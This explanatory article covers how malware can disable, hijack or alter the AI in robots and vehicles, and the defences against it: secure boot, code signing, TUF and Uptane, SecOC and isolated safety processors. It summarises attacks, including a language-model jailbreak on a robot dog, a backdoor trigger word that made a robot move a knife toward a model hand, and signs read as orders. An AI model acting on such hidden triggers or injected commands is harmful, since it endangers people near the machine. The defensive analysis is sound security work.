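# Can malware disable the AI in vehicles and robots, and how does its protection compare with that of ordinary computers?

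## What embedded AI systems are and what it means to disable one

An embedded system is a computer that a manufacturer builds into a machine to control it, such as the brake controller of a car or the board that moves the joints of a robot arm. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US standards agency, classifies such computers as operational technology, meaning programmable systems that detect or cause changes in the physical world and have their own requirements for performance, reliability and safety. Engineers have built machines this way for decades, but many of these machines now act on the output of a learned model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Driverless taxis and many warehouse robots work this way.

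Malware, software placed in a system to act against its owner or users, can disable the AI in a vehicle or robot once it controls a computer on the path from the sensors to the motors. It can then also change the machine's behaviour or take it over. Signed software, a main defence of phones and PCs, works in embedded systems too, and a separate safety processor can limit the physical damage. But protection depends heavily on the maker, and some robots on sale in early 2026 accepted updates without checking any signature.

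### A delivery robot, part by part

In a robot that delivers parcels along city pavements, for example, cameras, wheel sensors and a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) send data to a main computer. This computer runs an operating system, often a version of Linux. On top of that runs the learned model, which turns the sensor data into a short-term plan, such as slowing down and steering left around a pram. Other software on the same computer converts the plan into a speed and a steering angle and sends both over an internal network to the motor and brake controllers. These controllers are much smaller computers that set the current in a motor or the force on a brake. Each has its own firmware, the stored software that starts and runs a device's hardware. As the robot moves, the sensors send new data and the process repeats.

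The robot also connects to the outside through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a mobile-phone modem. The modem links it to the maker's cloud service, which assigns delivery jobs and lets staff look through the cameras when the robot gets stuck. The same connection delivers new software, known as over-the-air updates. An update can replace almost anything on the robot, including the learned model.

A car has the same chain with many more computers. In *A Survey of Remote Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Valasek and Miller (2014) put the number of embedded computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), at 20 to 100 per car. Most ECUs exchange short messages over shared wiring called the CAN bus. In many designs, a computer called a gateway controls which messages can pass between two internal networks.

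The Unitree Go2, a robot dog from a Chinese maker, is one example that people can buy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined it layer by layer in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*. The robot has a camera, a radar module for detecting obstacles, a main processor, a low-level motor controller, and an internal switch that connects a separate Nvidia computer for AI workloads. It communicates over Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 4G, and works with a phone app and the maker's cloud. The delivery robot has the same basic design, but with wheels and a parcel box.

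The AI that drives a car or runs a warehouse robot is almost always a specialised deep-learning model, according to Robert Blumofe, chief technology officer of the network company Akamai, in IT Brew's *At CES, it was all about robotics, from AI to security* (2026). That may be changing. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes robots in which large language models break a task into steps, and others in which a single model turns camera images and a spoken request directly into movements. The type of model matters less for malware than one might expect.

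### Who controls the computer controls the AI

A trained model is stored on the robot as a file of numbers, called model weights, which are set during training and determine what the model does. Ordinary software loads the weights into memory and combines them with the camera data. This calculation is mostly multiplication and addition, and nothing in it shows who supplied the weights.

An attacker with root access, which is full control over the computer's operating system, can defeat the AI in several ways, most of which require no knowledge of machine learning. The attacker can delete or replace the model's weights file, or stop the program that reads it. They can also leave the model alone and feed it old camera images, or let it run correctly but discard its output and use their own program to send speed commands to the wheels.

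Huang and colleagues reported ten flaws in the Go2 and concluded that the main risks came from the system around the model. One flaw was in the language model, whose safety rules worked better in some languages than in others. Most of the rest were common in cheap internet-connected devices: a fixed password, leaked Wi-Fi credentials, a phone-app service that accepted forged commands, and development ports that let anyone copy and modify the firmware.

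Other parts of the machine can limit what an attacker does with the main computer. A motor controller may ignore commands above a maximum speed, and some machines have a safety processor, a separate and simpler computer that checks the main one and can stop the machine. What the attacker can do then depends on whether he can also gain access to those parts.

### Safety and security

Engineers distinguish safety, which concerns harm from faults such as a worn brake or mud on a lens, from security, which concerns harm that adversaries cause deliberately. *From bits to atoms (2026)*, a survey of safety across the layers of AI systems that have a physical body, notes that heat, wear and calibration drift can corrupt the same signals and lead to the same accident as sensor spoofing and manipulated firmware. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot that fails to see an obstacle. This is a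 safety failure if the model simply misread the scene, but they call it a security-induced safety failure if someone put up a pattern designed to cause the misreading.

The distinction between accidental failure and deliberate attack matters because their risks have to be estimated differently. A safety engineer can estimate how often a part fails and add a backup, because two independent parts rarely fail at the same time. An attacker can deliberately make both fail together, and can do so repeatedly. If ten thousand robots run the same software, the attacker may be able to cause the failure in all of them on the same day, which random wear would not do.

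The measures still overlap. A brake that engages when the main computer stops sending signals will work whether the cause is a crashed program or malware. But the same brake makes it easier for an attacker who only wants to immobilize the robot, since stopping those signals is enough.

### Four outcomes

"Disable" covers several quite different events, and a defence that prevents one may do nothing about another. In terms of the delivery robot:

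- Stopped for a time: the robot halts or stops responding, and works again after a restart or once the interference ends.
- Bricked: the attack damages the robot's software so that it no longer starts, and someone has to repair or replace a part.
- Taken over: the attacker commands the wheels and brakes.
- Altered: the robot goes on working, and seems normal, but behaves wrongly in some respect that the attacker chose.

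MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, makes similar distinctions for industrial control systems. It separates temporary denial of control from manipulation of control and from sustained loss of control, in which operators cannot issue commands even after the interference has ended. It also warns that processes may appear to work normally after someone has altered them for a longer-term aim. The match is not exact, partly because a process under denial of control may still be running, which for a moving robot is much worse than a halt.

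Each outcome has happened to a real device, at least in research. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, reports that another team studying wireless tyre-pressure sensors accidentally bricked the ECU that received its radio signals. In the best-known takeover, in 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached the steering and brakes of a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment computer. Miller looked back on the attack about three years later in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*.

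Alteration is the hardest to notice. The small companion robot Eilik has its AI in the maker's cloud. According to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*, the researcher Sammy Azdoufal used poorly protected cloud settings to change the robot's AI model, voice and personality without modifying the robot itself. He says an owner would have seen no sign of the switch. An alteration can also stay inactive until something triggers it. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* describes an experiment at Binghamton University in which a robot cut a plastic apple as told, but moved the knife to a model hand when the request contained a planted trigger word. Security researchers call such hidden, triggered behaviour a backdoor.

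### The usual path of an attack

Valasek and Miller divide a remote attack on a car's controls into three stages, and the same division serves for robots.

The first is entry, in which the attacker gets his own code running on one of the machine's computers, typically one that handles signals from outside, or obtains a password or other credential that lets him in. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Finds Its Next Frontier in 5 Million Factory Robots* lists cameras, sensors, wireless links and update channels as ways in. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target credentials, cloud services and update channels. Entry alone is enough for some purposes, such as listening through a microphone attached to the computer the attacker has entered.

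The computer with the radio usually can't control the brakes directly, so the attacker must next get messages from its network to the brake controller's network. In some 2014 cars, both were on the same network, which made this trivial. In many others, the attacker had to trick the gateway between the networks or compromise it as well.

In the final stage, the attacker sends commands, or reprograms a controller so that it misbehaves by itself. This takes work because message formats differ between manufacturers and sometimes between model years, so a message that locks the brakes of one car will probably do nothing in another. Some controllers also ignore certain messages while the vehicle is moving. But the attacker may not need a flaw at this stage. The collision-prevention system of a Toyota Prius, for example, stopped the car when it received particular messages, as it was designed to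 do. Valasek and Miller therefore assumed that cars with more computer-controlled features are more exposed.

That assumption matters for machines that run on AI. In a conventional car, commands normally come from a person's hands and feet, and software that steers is an extra. In the delivery robot, commands normally come from the main computer, so malware that reaches it does not need to imitate another source. The middle stage can then almost disappear unless the designers put some check between that computer and the wheels.

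Liu and colleagues describe an attack as a tuple ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩, where B₀ is the first trust boundary the attacker breaks, M is the mechanism, P is the path along which the effect spreads, and E is the final effect. The notation is useful for attacks that involve no malware. If someone holds up a sign and a robot's model treats the words on it as an order, B₀ is the scene in front of the camera, and every computer in the robot still runs the manufacturer's unaltered software.

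### How close the attacker has to be

Attacks also differ in reach. Some need physical contact with the machine, for example through a service port behind a panel. Some work within radio range, over Bluetooth or a similar link. Others need access to the machine's local network, such as the Wi-Fi at the depot where a robot charges. Others work from anywhere over the internet.

Checkoway and colleagues made an early classification of this kind for cars in 2011. Critics of their previous work had objected that anyone able to plug a device into a car could just as well cut the brake lines, so the researchers left out direct physical access and studied three other routes: indirect physical access, short-range wireless (5 to 300 metres, depending on the channel) and long-range wireless (over a kilometre). In indirect access, something else carries the attack in, such as a garage's infected laptop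 that mechanics connect to every car they service, or a doctored song file. Many car media systems were connected to the CAN bus, to play chimes or to share a common route for firmware updates, so an attacker who compromised the CD player could go on to other ECUs.

The objection about brake lines is fair for a single car and a single victim, but weaker where software persists or spreads. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network (2025)* lists mechanics, valets and renters among those with enough access to install malware through the diagnostic port, unplug, and leave no physical trace. Physical access to one machine can also give an attacker access to others. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* reports that a researcher opened one robot vacuum, extracted a digital certificate, and found that the maker's cloud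 let anyone holding it communicate over the internet with other people's vacuums in the same region. He saw more than 1.5 million devices there in a day. About 673,000 responded in a way that suggested they could run remote commands, though he did not establish that each one was exploitable.

Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes demonstrations in Shanghai in which a short-range wireless attack hijacked robots and spread to others nearby. On local networks, attacks can move in either direction between robots and the network; a researcher at the security firm Rapid7 told IT Brew that testers had got into back-end networks and from there into other robots. Robots can also be exposed over the internet. Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open your home network* reports that roughly 6,000 Yarbo garden robots shared one root password and had a built-in remote connection. Yarbo confirmed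 the core findings and began sending out fixes.

Published ratings of software flaws use slightly different terms. OpenSSF's *Adjacent Attacker* (2024) lists the common scoring system's levels as physical, local, adjacent and network. "Adjacent" covers both radio range and the local network. "Local" means that the attacker works from the device itself or tricks a user into helping, not that the attacker is on the local network.

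### Hashes, signatures and encryption

To last, most of these attacks must change the software on the machine. Whether the robot can detect the change depends on basic cryptography.

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. NIST's *Guideline for Using Crypto Standards in the Fed. Gov't* describes a check that compares a hash H₁, computed when the file is known to be good, with a hash H₂, computed from the file as it is now. If H₁ = H₂, one can assume that nothing has changed. Changing a single number in a model's weights file will make the two differ. The check is weak if H₁ arrives with the update, because an attacker who swaps the file will swap the hash too.

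A digital signature closes that gap. The maker of the delivery robot creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private one secret and builds the public one into every robot. To release an update, the maker hashes the file and computes a signature from the hash and the private key. The robot hashes the file it receives and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) states that anyone can verify a signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. A valid signature therefore shows who approved the file and that it has not changed since. It does not show that the file is free of mistakes, and it proves nothing once the private key leaks. Attaching such signatures to software is called code signing. A robot that repeats the check at each stage of every startup has secure boot.

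Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. This protects the maker's secrets but gives the robot little evidence of where the file came from. In the simplest arrangement, the same key scrambles and unscrambles the file, so every robot needs a copy to read its updates. Anyone who extracts the key from one robot can then produce files that all the others will decrypt without error.

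Unitree's robots had this problem. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442 Detail*, the official record of the flaw, states that outsiders could alter firmware updates and the robots would accept them as genuine. All of the models the company offered in February 2026 appeared to be affected. The record adds that there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker still needed a way to deliver it. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the discoverers' own account, states that an attacker who did so could overwrite the whole operating system, with possible results ranging from a permanently destroyed robot to a backdoor that survives later updates. It suggests a signature check as the remedy. Taking a robot apart would then reveal only the public key, which is used to verify updates and can't be used to sign a forged one.

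## How signed software is meant to keep malware out

A signature protects a robot only if a program on the robot checks it, and malware with root access can replace that program with one that reports every file as valid. A second program could check the first, but the malware could replace that one too. Secure boot avoids this problem by starting the checks from code that nobody can change because the chip's manufacturer built it into the silicon.

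### From the chip to the model file

When the delivery robot starts, its main processor first runs a short program in read-only memory, called the boot ROM. The same chip contains a row of fuses, tiny links that the robot's maker burns at the factory and that software cannot restore. The pattern of burnt fuses stores a fingerprint of the maker's public key, typically its SHA-256 hash. The hash takes 256 fuses, while a 2048-bit RSA key would take at least 2,048. The boot ROM and the fuses together form the robot's root of trust, and every later check is reliable only if both are correct.

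Start-up then goes through several stages:

1. The boot ROM loads the bootloader, a small program that prepares memory and storage, together with a public key and a signature. It hashes the key and compares the result with the fuses. If they match, it uses the key to check the bootloader's signature, and only then runs the bootloader.
2. The bootloader checks the core of the operating system in the same way, often with a different key that it carries inside itself.
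3. The operating system checks its own files. These can run to gigabytes, and hashing them all would delay the start, so many Linux systems keep a tree of hashes. Only the top hash needs a signature, and the system checks each block of a file when a program reads it.
4. The operating system starts the applications, including the one that loads the learned model, and the same kind of check can cover them and the file of model weights.

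Makers don't have to extend the chain to stage four. Because weights files are large and change often, makers may be tempted to keep them in a storage area that the earlier checks don't cover. An attacker could then swap the model, and every signature on the robot would still verify. Makers can prevent this by putting the hash of the weights in a signed list or by signing the model file itself.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. A phone can show an error and wait, but a brake controller has to work a fraction of a second after the driver starts the car, and one that refuses to start is also dangerous. Under the Secure Hardware Extension, an early specification from German carmakers, a controller that fails the check may still run, but its hardware locks some of the cryptographic keys, so it can no longer prove its identity to the rest of the car.

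### One changed bit, and an old version

Suppose the robot runs version 7 of its software and the maker releases version 8. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) explains the algebra behind a common family of signatures. The maker picks a secret number x and publishes y = gˣ mod p, where g and the large prime p are public. To sign a file m with hash H(m), the maker's computer picks a fresh random number k and calculates

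r = (gᵏ mod p) mod q

s = k⁻¹ · (H(m) + x·r) mod q

where q is another public prime. The signature is the pair (r, s). The robot has y but not x, and it checks whether

r = [(g^H(m) · yʳ)^(1/s) mod p] mod q

with 1/s meaning the inverse of s modulo q. For a genuine signature this works out, because g^H(m) · yʳ equals g^(H(m) + x·r), which equals g^(k·s), and the exponent 1/s turns that back into gᵏ. The elliptic-curve version, ECDSA, replaces powers of g with repeated addition of a point on a curve, which permits much shorter keys.

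If an attacker changes one bit in the weights file of version 8, about half of the 256 bits in the hash change, the two sides of the equation no longer match, and the robot discards the update. The attacker can easily compute the new hash, but computing a matching s requires x, and working back from y to x (the discrete logarithm problem) is supposed to take more computation than anyone can manage.

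The random number k needs to be protected as carefully as the signing key x. Trail of Bits cites the LadderLeak attack, which recovered signing keys from less than one bit of information about each k. If a maker's random number generator is poor, attackers can work out its key from the signatures on its published updates, even if the key itself is well guarded.

An attacker who can't forge a new file may try an old one that the maker signed. For example, version 5 of a robot's software might have a flaw in its Wi-Fi code that lets strangers in. Even after the maker fixes the flaw in a later version, the signature on version 5 stays valid, so the robot needs rollback protection to reject it. The robot keeps a counter in fuses or specially protected memory that can only go up. If the counter is at 7, the robot reads the number 5 in the signed file and refuses the file because 5 is lower.

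The number of fuses is limited, so makers often raise the counter only for releases that fix a security flaw. Raising it before confirming that version 8 starts properly leaves the robot with no older version to fall back on if the update fails, but waiting leaves the old flaw open to attackers a little longer.

### Dividing the power to sign

Rollback protection doesn't help a robot that is never notified of version 8. An attacker who controls the robot's connection can keep offering version 7, which passes both the signature and rollback checks, while exploiting a flaw that version 8 would have fixed. If the maker keeps a single signing key on the update server, anyone who breaks into the server can also sign malware for every robot the company has sold.

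The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of academic work by Justin Cappos and others, deals with both problems by giving different keys different jobs:

- Root keys sign the list of keys that count for every other job. The maker keeps them offline, and can require, say, three out of five key holders to sign.
- The targets key signs a list of the update files, with the length and hash of each.
- The snapshot key signs the version numbers of all the current lists, so that nobody can combine an old list with a new one.
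- The timestamp key signs a short note of which snapshot is the latest. The note expires quickly, perhaps after a day, and a robot that receives only expired notes can tell that something is wrong.

What a thief gains depends on which keys he has. The table assumes he also controls the update server or the robots' connection to it.

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new updates until other signed lists expire |
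| Timestamp and snapshot | Also offer genuine lists in combinations the maker never released |
| Targets only | Nothing yet, because robots want fresh snapshot and timestamp signatures as well |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Install malware until the root key holders replace the stolen keys |
| Enough root keys | All of the above, and replace the maker's own keys |

The timestamp and snapshot keys usually have to be on a server that is always online, so an attacker who breaks into that server probably gets both. Keeping the targets key somewhere else is therefore very important.

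Cars need more than this because two cars of the same model may contain different ECUs, a new brake program may work only with a new gateway program, and some ECUs are too weak to process all of those lists. Uptane, the vehicle version of TUF, came from New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It uses two repositories. The image repository holds every program the maker has released, with lists that people sign using offline keys. The director repository, which is online, receives a signed report of what each ECU in a particular car is running and returns signed instructions about what to install.

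A capable ECU installs a program only if both repositories give the same hash and length for it. An attacker who steals only the director's keys can therefore send a car genuine programs in a harmful combination, such as a brake program that doesn't match the gateway, but can't introduce a program of his own. The image repository's keys alone allow neither attack, but with both sets he can install malware. Small ECUs are more vulnerable because they check only the director's signature and rely on a larger computer in the car to do the other checks. An attacker who has the director's key and controls that larger computer can install any program on them.

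### Keys in hardware, and messages inside the machine

The manufacturer keeps its signing key at its offices in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that uses keys on request without releasing them. An attacker who breaks into the build server may get the HSM to sign malware, but should lose that ability when the company cuts off their access, because they never had a copy of the key.

Smaller HSMs are built into the machines themselves. In many car controllers, the HSM is a separate core on the same chip with its own memory, and the main program can use it for calculations but can't read its keys. PCs and some industrial computers use a similar chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). These chips make stealing keys more expensive, but not impossible. In *What do we do with keys?*, the security developer Garrett (2026) puts the cost of extracting a private key from a TPM at a few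 tens of thousands of dollars at most. That is a lot to spend on one robot but very little if every robot in a fleet holds the same key, which is why well-designed products give each unit its own.

Embedded HSMs also make it possible to authenticate messages on a machine's internal network. A message on the CAN bus carries no proof of who sent it, so any computer on the wiring can send a brake command. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that sets standards for vehicle software, has a scheme for this called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). Sender and receiver share a secret key K. For each message the sender computes

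tag = the first 24 bits of CMAC_K(ID ‖ data ‖ F)

where CMAC is a checksum that only a holder of K can compute, ID identifies the type of message, F is a counter that rises with every message, and ‖ means joining end to end. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares. The counter stops an attacker from recording a genuine brake command and playing it back later.

The tag is short because a classic CAN message has room for only 8 bytes. One standard SecOC profile uses 3 of them for the tag and 1 for the last part of the counter, which leaves 4 for the data. A random guess at a 24-bit tag succeeds about once in 16.8 million tries. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker would need almost two days on average to get one forged message through. Flooding the bus with 4,000 guesses a second would cut that to about 70 minutes, though a receiver that counts failed messages should detect the attack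 long before then.

SecOC prevents a hijacked entertainment computer from impersonating the steering controller, as long as the entertainment computer doesn't have the steering key. It doesn't stop an attacker from jamming the bus. It also doesn't help when the attacker is on the computer that is supposed to send the commands. For example, malware on the delivery robot's main computer can have the HSM compute a correct tag for any speed command.

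### What a valid signature proves

If the check succeeds for a file m and a public key y, someone who could use the matching private key approved a file with the hash H(m). Nobody knows how to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so that file was m.

Signed software can still contain flaws. The maker approved version 5 of the robot's software with the security hole already in it. A large machine's signed software contains millions of lines of code, many from outside suppliers, and the person who signs it has read almost none of them.

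Signatures also don't guarantee that memory stays clean after start-up, because secure boot checks files when the computer loads them. An attacker who later sends a malformed Wi-Fi packet to a flawed program can make it run the attacker's instructions in memory without changing any file in storage. A restart removes such malware, and since robots restart often, the attacker has to get in again each time. But a robot also stores unsigned data, such as maps, logs and settings. If a flawed program reads a settings file that an attacker has altered to exploit it, the infection returns every time the robot starts.

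A maker that keeps its signing key secure can still sign compromised software without knowing it. An intruder on the build server can insert malware into a program before an employee signs it. The maker could also train a model on data that someone has tampered with and then sign the resulting weights.

Signing can keep malware out only if the manufacturer signs the software and the device checks the signature. The robot maker Unitree encrypted its updates but didn't sign them, and some industrial controllers in Poland ran with their signature checks switched off.

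### The age of the cryptography

All these designs assume that nobody can calculate a private key from a public one. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum algorithms should withstand quantum computers, which could in principle solve the problems behind today's signatures. In its release, reproduced in Slashdot's *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the NSA also cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. It emphasized firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, because their algorithms "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime".

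On the same day, the NSA and two other US agencies issued a calmer joint statement. They wrote that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). The two texts are compatible if an attack exists that only a few organisations have the resources to carry out. Mozilla takes roughly this view in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. It had no inside knowledge, but it assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system.

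Nobody has officially named the system. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official as saying that the warning concerns a discovery separate from the theoretical papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that by 6 December Anthropic had declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the NSA had replied to questions.

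Outside experts have mostly settled on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve with 256-bit numbers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, examined the algorithms that the NSA wants organisations to look for in their systems. The list includes elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, as well as EdDSA, a signature method whose usual form, Ed25519, also uses numbers of about 256 bits. It doesn't include RSA, an older signature method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

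Garrett thinks the evidence fits badly with the innocent explanation, that the NSA is simply repeating its 2015 decision to drop P-256 from its recommendations. P-256 is usually estimated to be about as strong as 3072-bit RSA, yet the NSA still tolerates the weaker 2048-bit RSA in old equipment. Google's behaviour also counts against the innocent explanation. *Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that Google plans to have its Chrome browser reject website certificates that depend on an issuing authority's P-256 key from 15 March 2027, about fifteen weeks after the announcement. It therefore seems likely that an attack on P-256 exists. The resources it requires are unknown, so it is unclear whether a criminal gang or only a large state could use it to forge a robot's firmware.

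### RSA with 1024-bit keys

Using RSA does not necessarily make a machine better protected, because the key length can become outdated during the machine's service life. According to Mozilla, the minimum key length for the web became 1024 bits in 2012 and rose to 2048 bits in 2014. A controller designed in 2012 around a 1024-bit key and kept in service for 15 years would still be using that key length in 2027.

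Two results from autumn 2026 bear on such keys. In the earlier one, researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria found a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key. The attacker needs temporary access to a system that applies the private key to any number he submits, without the padding (fixed extra data) that normal signatures add. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the researchers carried out the attack on commercial HSMs, and that some code-signing systems use the same kind of interface. After enough queries and a large calculation, the attacker can forge signatures offline. For a 1024-bit key, the calculation took about 1,380 core-years (years of work by a single processor core), according to the Russian security magazine Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость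 RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). Factoring the key would take 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years. A cluster of 10,000 cores could do 1,380 core-years of work in about 50 days.

This undermines one purpose of the HSM, which is to ensure that an intruder who can use it for a limited time can't sign anything after losing access. If the maker's HSM accepts unpadded requests and the key has 1024 bits, the intruder may be able to keep signing indefinitely. HSMs that sign only padded messages don't give the intruder the access this attack needs, and at 2048 bits the calculation grows to about 2⁹⁰ operations, which is far too many to carry out.

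In November 2026 Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, weakened the padding. The Russian report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) explains that the padding stops protecting a signature if the attacker controls about half or more of the block that the signer processes. The new method improves on the best earlier attack on 1024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600. It probably doesn't work on ordinary firmware signatures, because a SHA-256 hash fills only a quarter of a 1024-bit block and an attacker can't choose the hash's bits freely.

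The agents' other result, on factoring many keys of the same length together, is more worrying for old machines. It cuts the average work needed to factor each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of 30 compared with earlier methods. An attacker who has factored one key could then factor other manufacturers' boot keys with less work, using only their public keys, which anyone can read out of a device. Neither result threatens keys of 2048 bits or more.

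### Fifteen years with the same key

Hurst gives three reasons why the web can drop P-256 in a few months. Browser makers decide which certificates count, the certificates expire within 200 days and most renew automatically, and every browser already supports the alternatives. A car has none of these advantages. Its key fingerprint is stored in fuses, and the program that checks the first signature is in read-only memory. If that program can handle only P-256, no update can add support for anything else. Hurst compares a device maker's boot key to a certificate authority's key because everything below it depends on its signature and it lasts for years, which makes even an expensive attack worthwhile.

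Splitting the keys, as TUF and Uptane do, forces a thief to break into several places, but it does little to stop an attacker who can calculate private keys from public ones. If all the keys use the same curve and three of five people must sign, the attacker only has to repeat the calculation three times. Makers can avoid this by using different kinds of algorithm for different keys, which TUF allows. An attacker could also use rollback protection to block genuine updates, because a forged update with a very high version number would raise the robot's counter above theirs.

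A weakness in elliptic curves doesn't affect SecOC's tags, because SecOC uses secret keys and no public ones, but it could affect how a factory or workshop distributes those keys. The hash in the fuses is also safe for now.

Makers can still reduce the damage on machines already sold. The program that receives over-the-air updates is ordinary software, so the maker can replace it with one that requires an additional post-quantum signature. Forged updates sent over the internet would then fail. The boot ROM would still accept forged bootloaders, so secure boot could not remove an intruder who had already got in. But to install a forged bootloader, an attacker would first have to write to the robot's storage, either by opening the robot or by getting root access some other way. The replacement program also has to reach the machine in time. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica*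 notes that, in general, an attacker can use an old root key to deceive a car that still trusts it, even if the car has since received new keys.

New machines can have post-quantum checks in the boot ROM from the start. These checks use larger signatures. Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms* lists 64 bytes for an Ed25519 signature and 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standard. The difference is negligible in a firmware file of several megabytes, though it may strain a very small controller. The public key also grows, from 32 bytes to 1,312, but the fuses hold only its hash.

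Choosing the signature algorithm is harder because it has to last as long as the machine. Anthropic's papers of 30 November describe a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The attack has no practical effect at real key sizes, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Hash-based signatures, an older approach, assume only that the hash function is secure, and the NSA's standards already allow them for firmware. Cloudflare lists one such scheme, LMS, with a 48-byte public key and a 1,112-byte signature. With LMS, the manufacturer must keep exact records of which one-time keys it has used, because signing two different updates with the same key can allow forgeries.

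US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that older systems that cannot run them face removal by 2030. Those rules don't cover delivery robots or family cars. Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* argues that buyers of long-lived equipment should require in their contracts that its cryptography can be changed, with tests and agreed costs. Buyers who skip this may have to replace the whole computer around 2035 to change the key.

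## How isolated safety processors are meant to limit the damage

Signature checks don't keep all malware out, since a maker can sign a program that has a security hole in it. Designers of cars and robots therefore add a second line of defence in case the main computer crashes, makes errors or comes under an attacker's control. In the delivery robot, the main computer then sends only a requested speed and steering angle, and a part that malware on that computer can't change controls whether the request reaches the wheels. Engineers developed most of these parts to deal with faults, and the protection they give against malware ranges from good to almost none.

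### Gateways

A gateway between two internal networks passes on only the messages on its approved list. In a car, it might let the entertainment computer read the vehicle's speed, so that the music gets louder on a motorway, but block any brake commands from that computer. It can also limit how often it passes on a message, which keeps a hijacked computer from flooding the brake network.

A gateway checks a message's type but often can't check whether its contents are safe. The delivery robot's main computer has to send speed commands, so they are on the list of allowed messages. The gateway will therefore pass a command to drive at full speed into a crowd. The gateway also has its own firmware, and if it accepts new firmware from the entertainment side, an attacker there can replace the list.

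### Hypervisors and separation kernels

Extra computers cost money, take up space and use battery power. Many makers therefore put the AI and the safety-critical software on one chip and divide the chip with a hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems and gives each its own memory and ports. If a program on one side tries to write to the other side's memory, the chip blocks it. An attacker with root access on one side controls that side's operating system but not the hypervisor. A separation kernel does much the same with as little code as possible, so that people can test it thoroughly or even prove it correct. One such kernel, seL4, kept trusted and untrusted software apart on an unmanned helicopter in the US military's HACMS trials.

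Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, divided the computer of a small four-wheeled rover in this way. One side ran the neural network and had the camera and the internet connection. The other, the safe side, had the lidar and the cable to the motors, but no internet access. The two sides exchanged data through two areas of shared memory, each writable by only one side. The network could request a speed by writing it to one of these areas, but software on the safe side decided what to send to the motors. More than 99% of round trips between the sides took 10 microseconds or less, which is negligible in a 100-millisecond control cycle.

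The two sides still share a chip, so a flaw in the hypervisor can expose both. Malware can also put malformed data in the shared memory to exploit a bug in the program that reads it. Short, fixed-length messages give an attacker fewer ways to do this.

### Lockstep and watchdogs

In a lockstep processor, two cores run the same instructions on the same data, and a circuit compares their results. If radiation flips a bit in one core, the results differ and the circuit raises an alarm. One core runs slightly behind the other, by two clock cycles in one design from the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Without this offset, a dip in the supply voltage could cause the same error in both cores. *SafeLS* (Sarraseca, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) points out that a comparison can't detect identical errors.

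For the same reason, lockstep doesn't detect malware. If an attacker changes a brake program so that it releases the brakes at 50 km/h, both cores run the changed program and release the brakes, so the comparison finds no mismatch. EEJournal's *Two Cores When One Won't Do* (2017) makes the same point about ordinary bugs, where the processor gives the correct result for its program but not the intended one. Lockstep may help against an attacker who physically disturbs the chip, for example with a voltage pulse, because that produces a fault.

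A watchdog timer is a counter that restarts a computer, or stops the machine, unless the software resets it in time. Suppose a robot's main program resets its watchdog every 50 milliseconds and the limit is 200 milliseconds. If the program freezes, the wheels stop within 200 milliseconds. Malware that has taken over the main computer can prevent this stop by continuing to reset the counter.

Stricter versions require more than a regular signal. The German car industry's E-GAS concept for engine control, which Texas Instruments calls a well-trusted safety architecture, has three levels. The first runs the engine. The second separately calculates the most torque the driver could have requested, and intervenes if the engine is producing more. The third uses a separate chip to send the processor test questions and check the answers. Malware with full control of the processor can probably answer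 these questions, because the code that calculates the answers is on the same processor.

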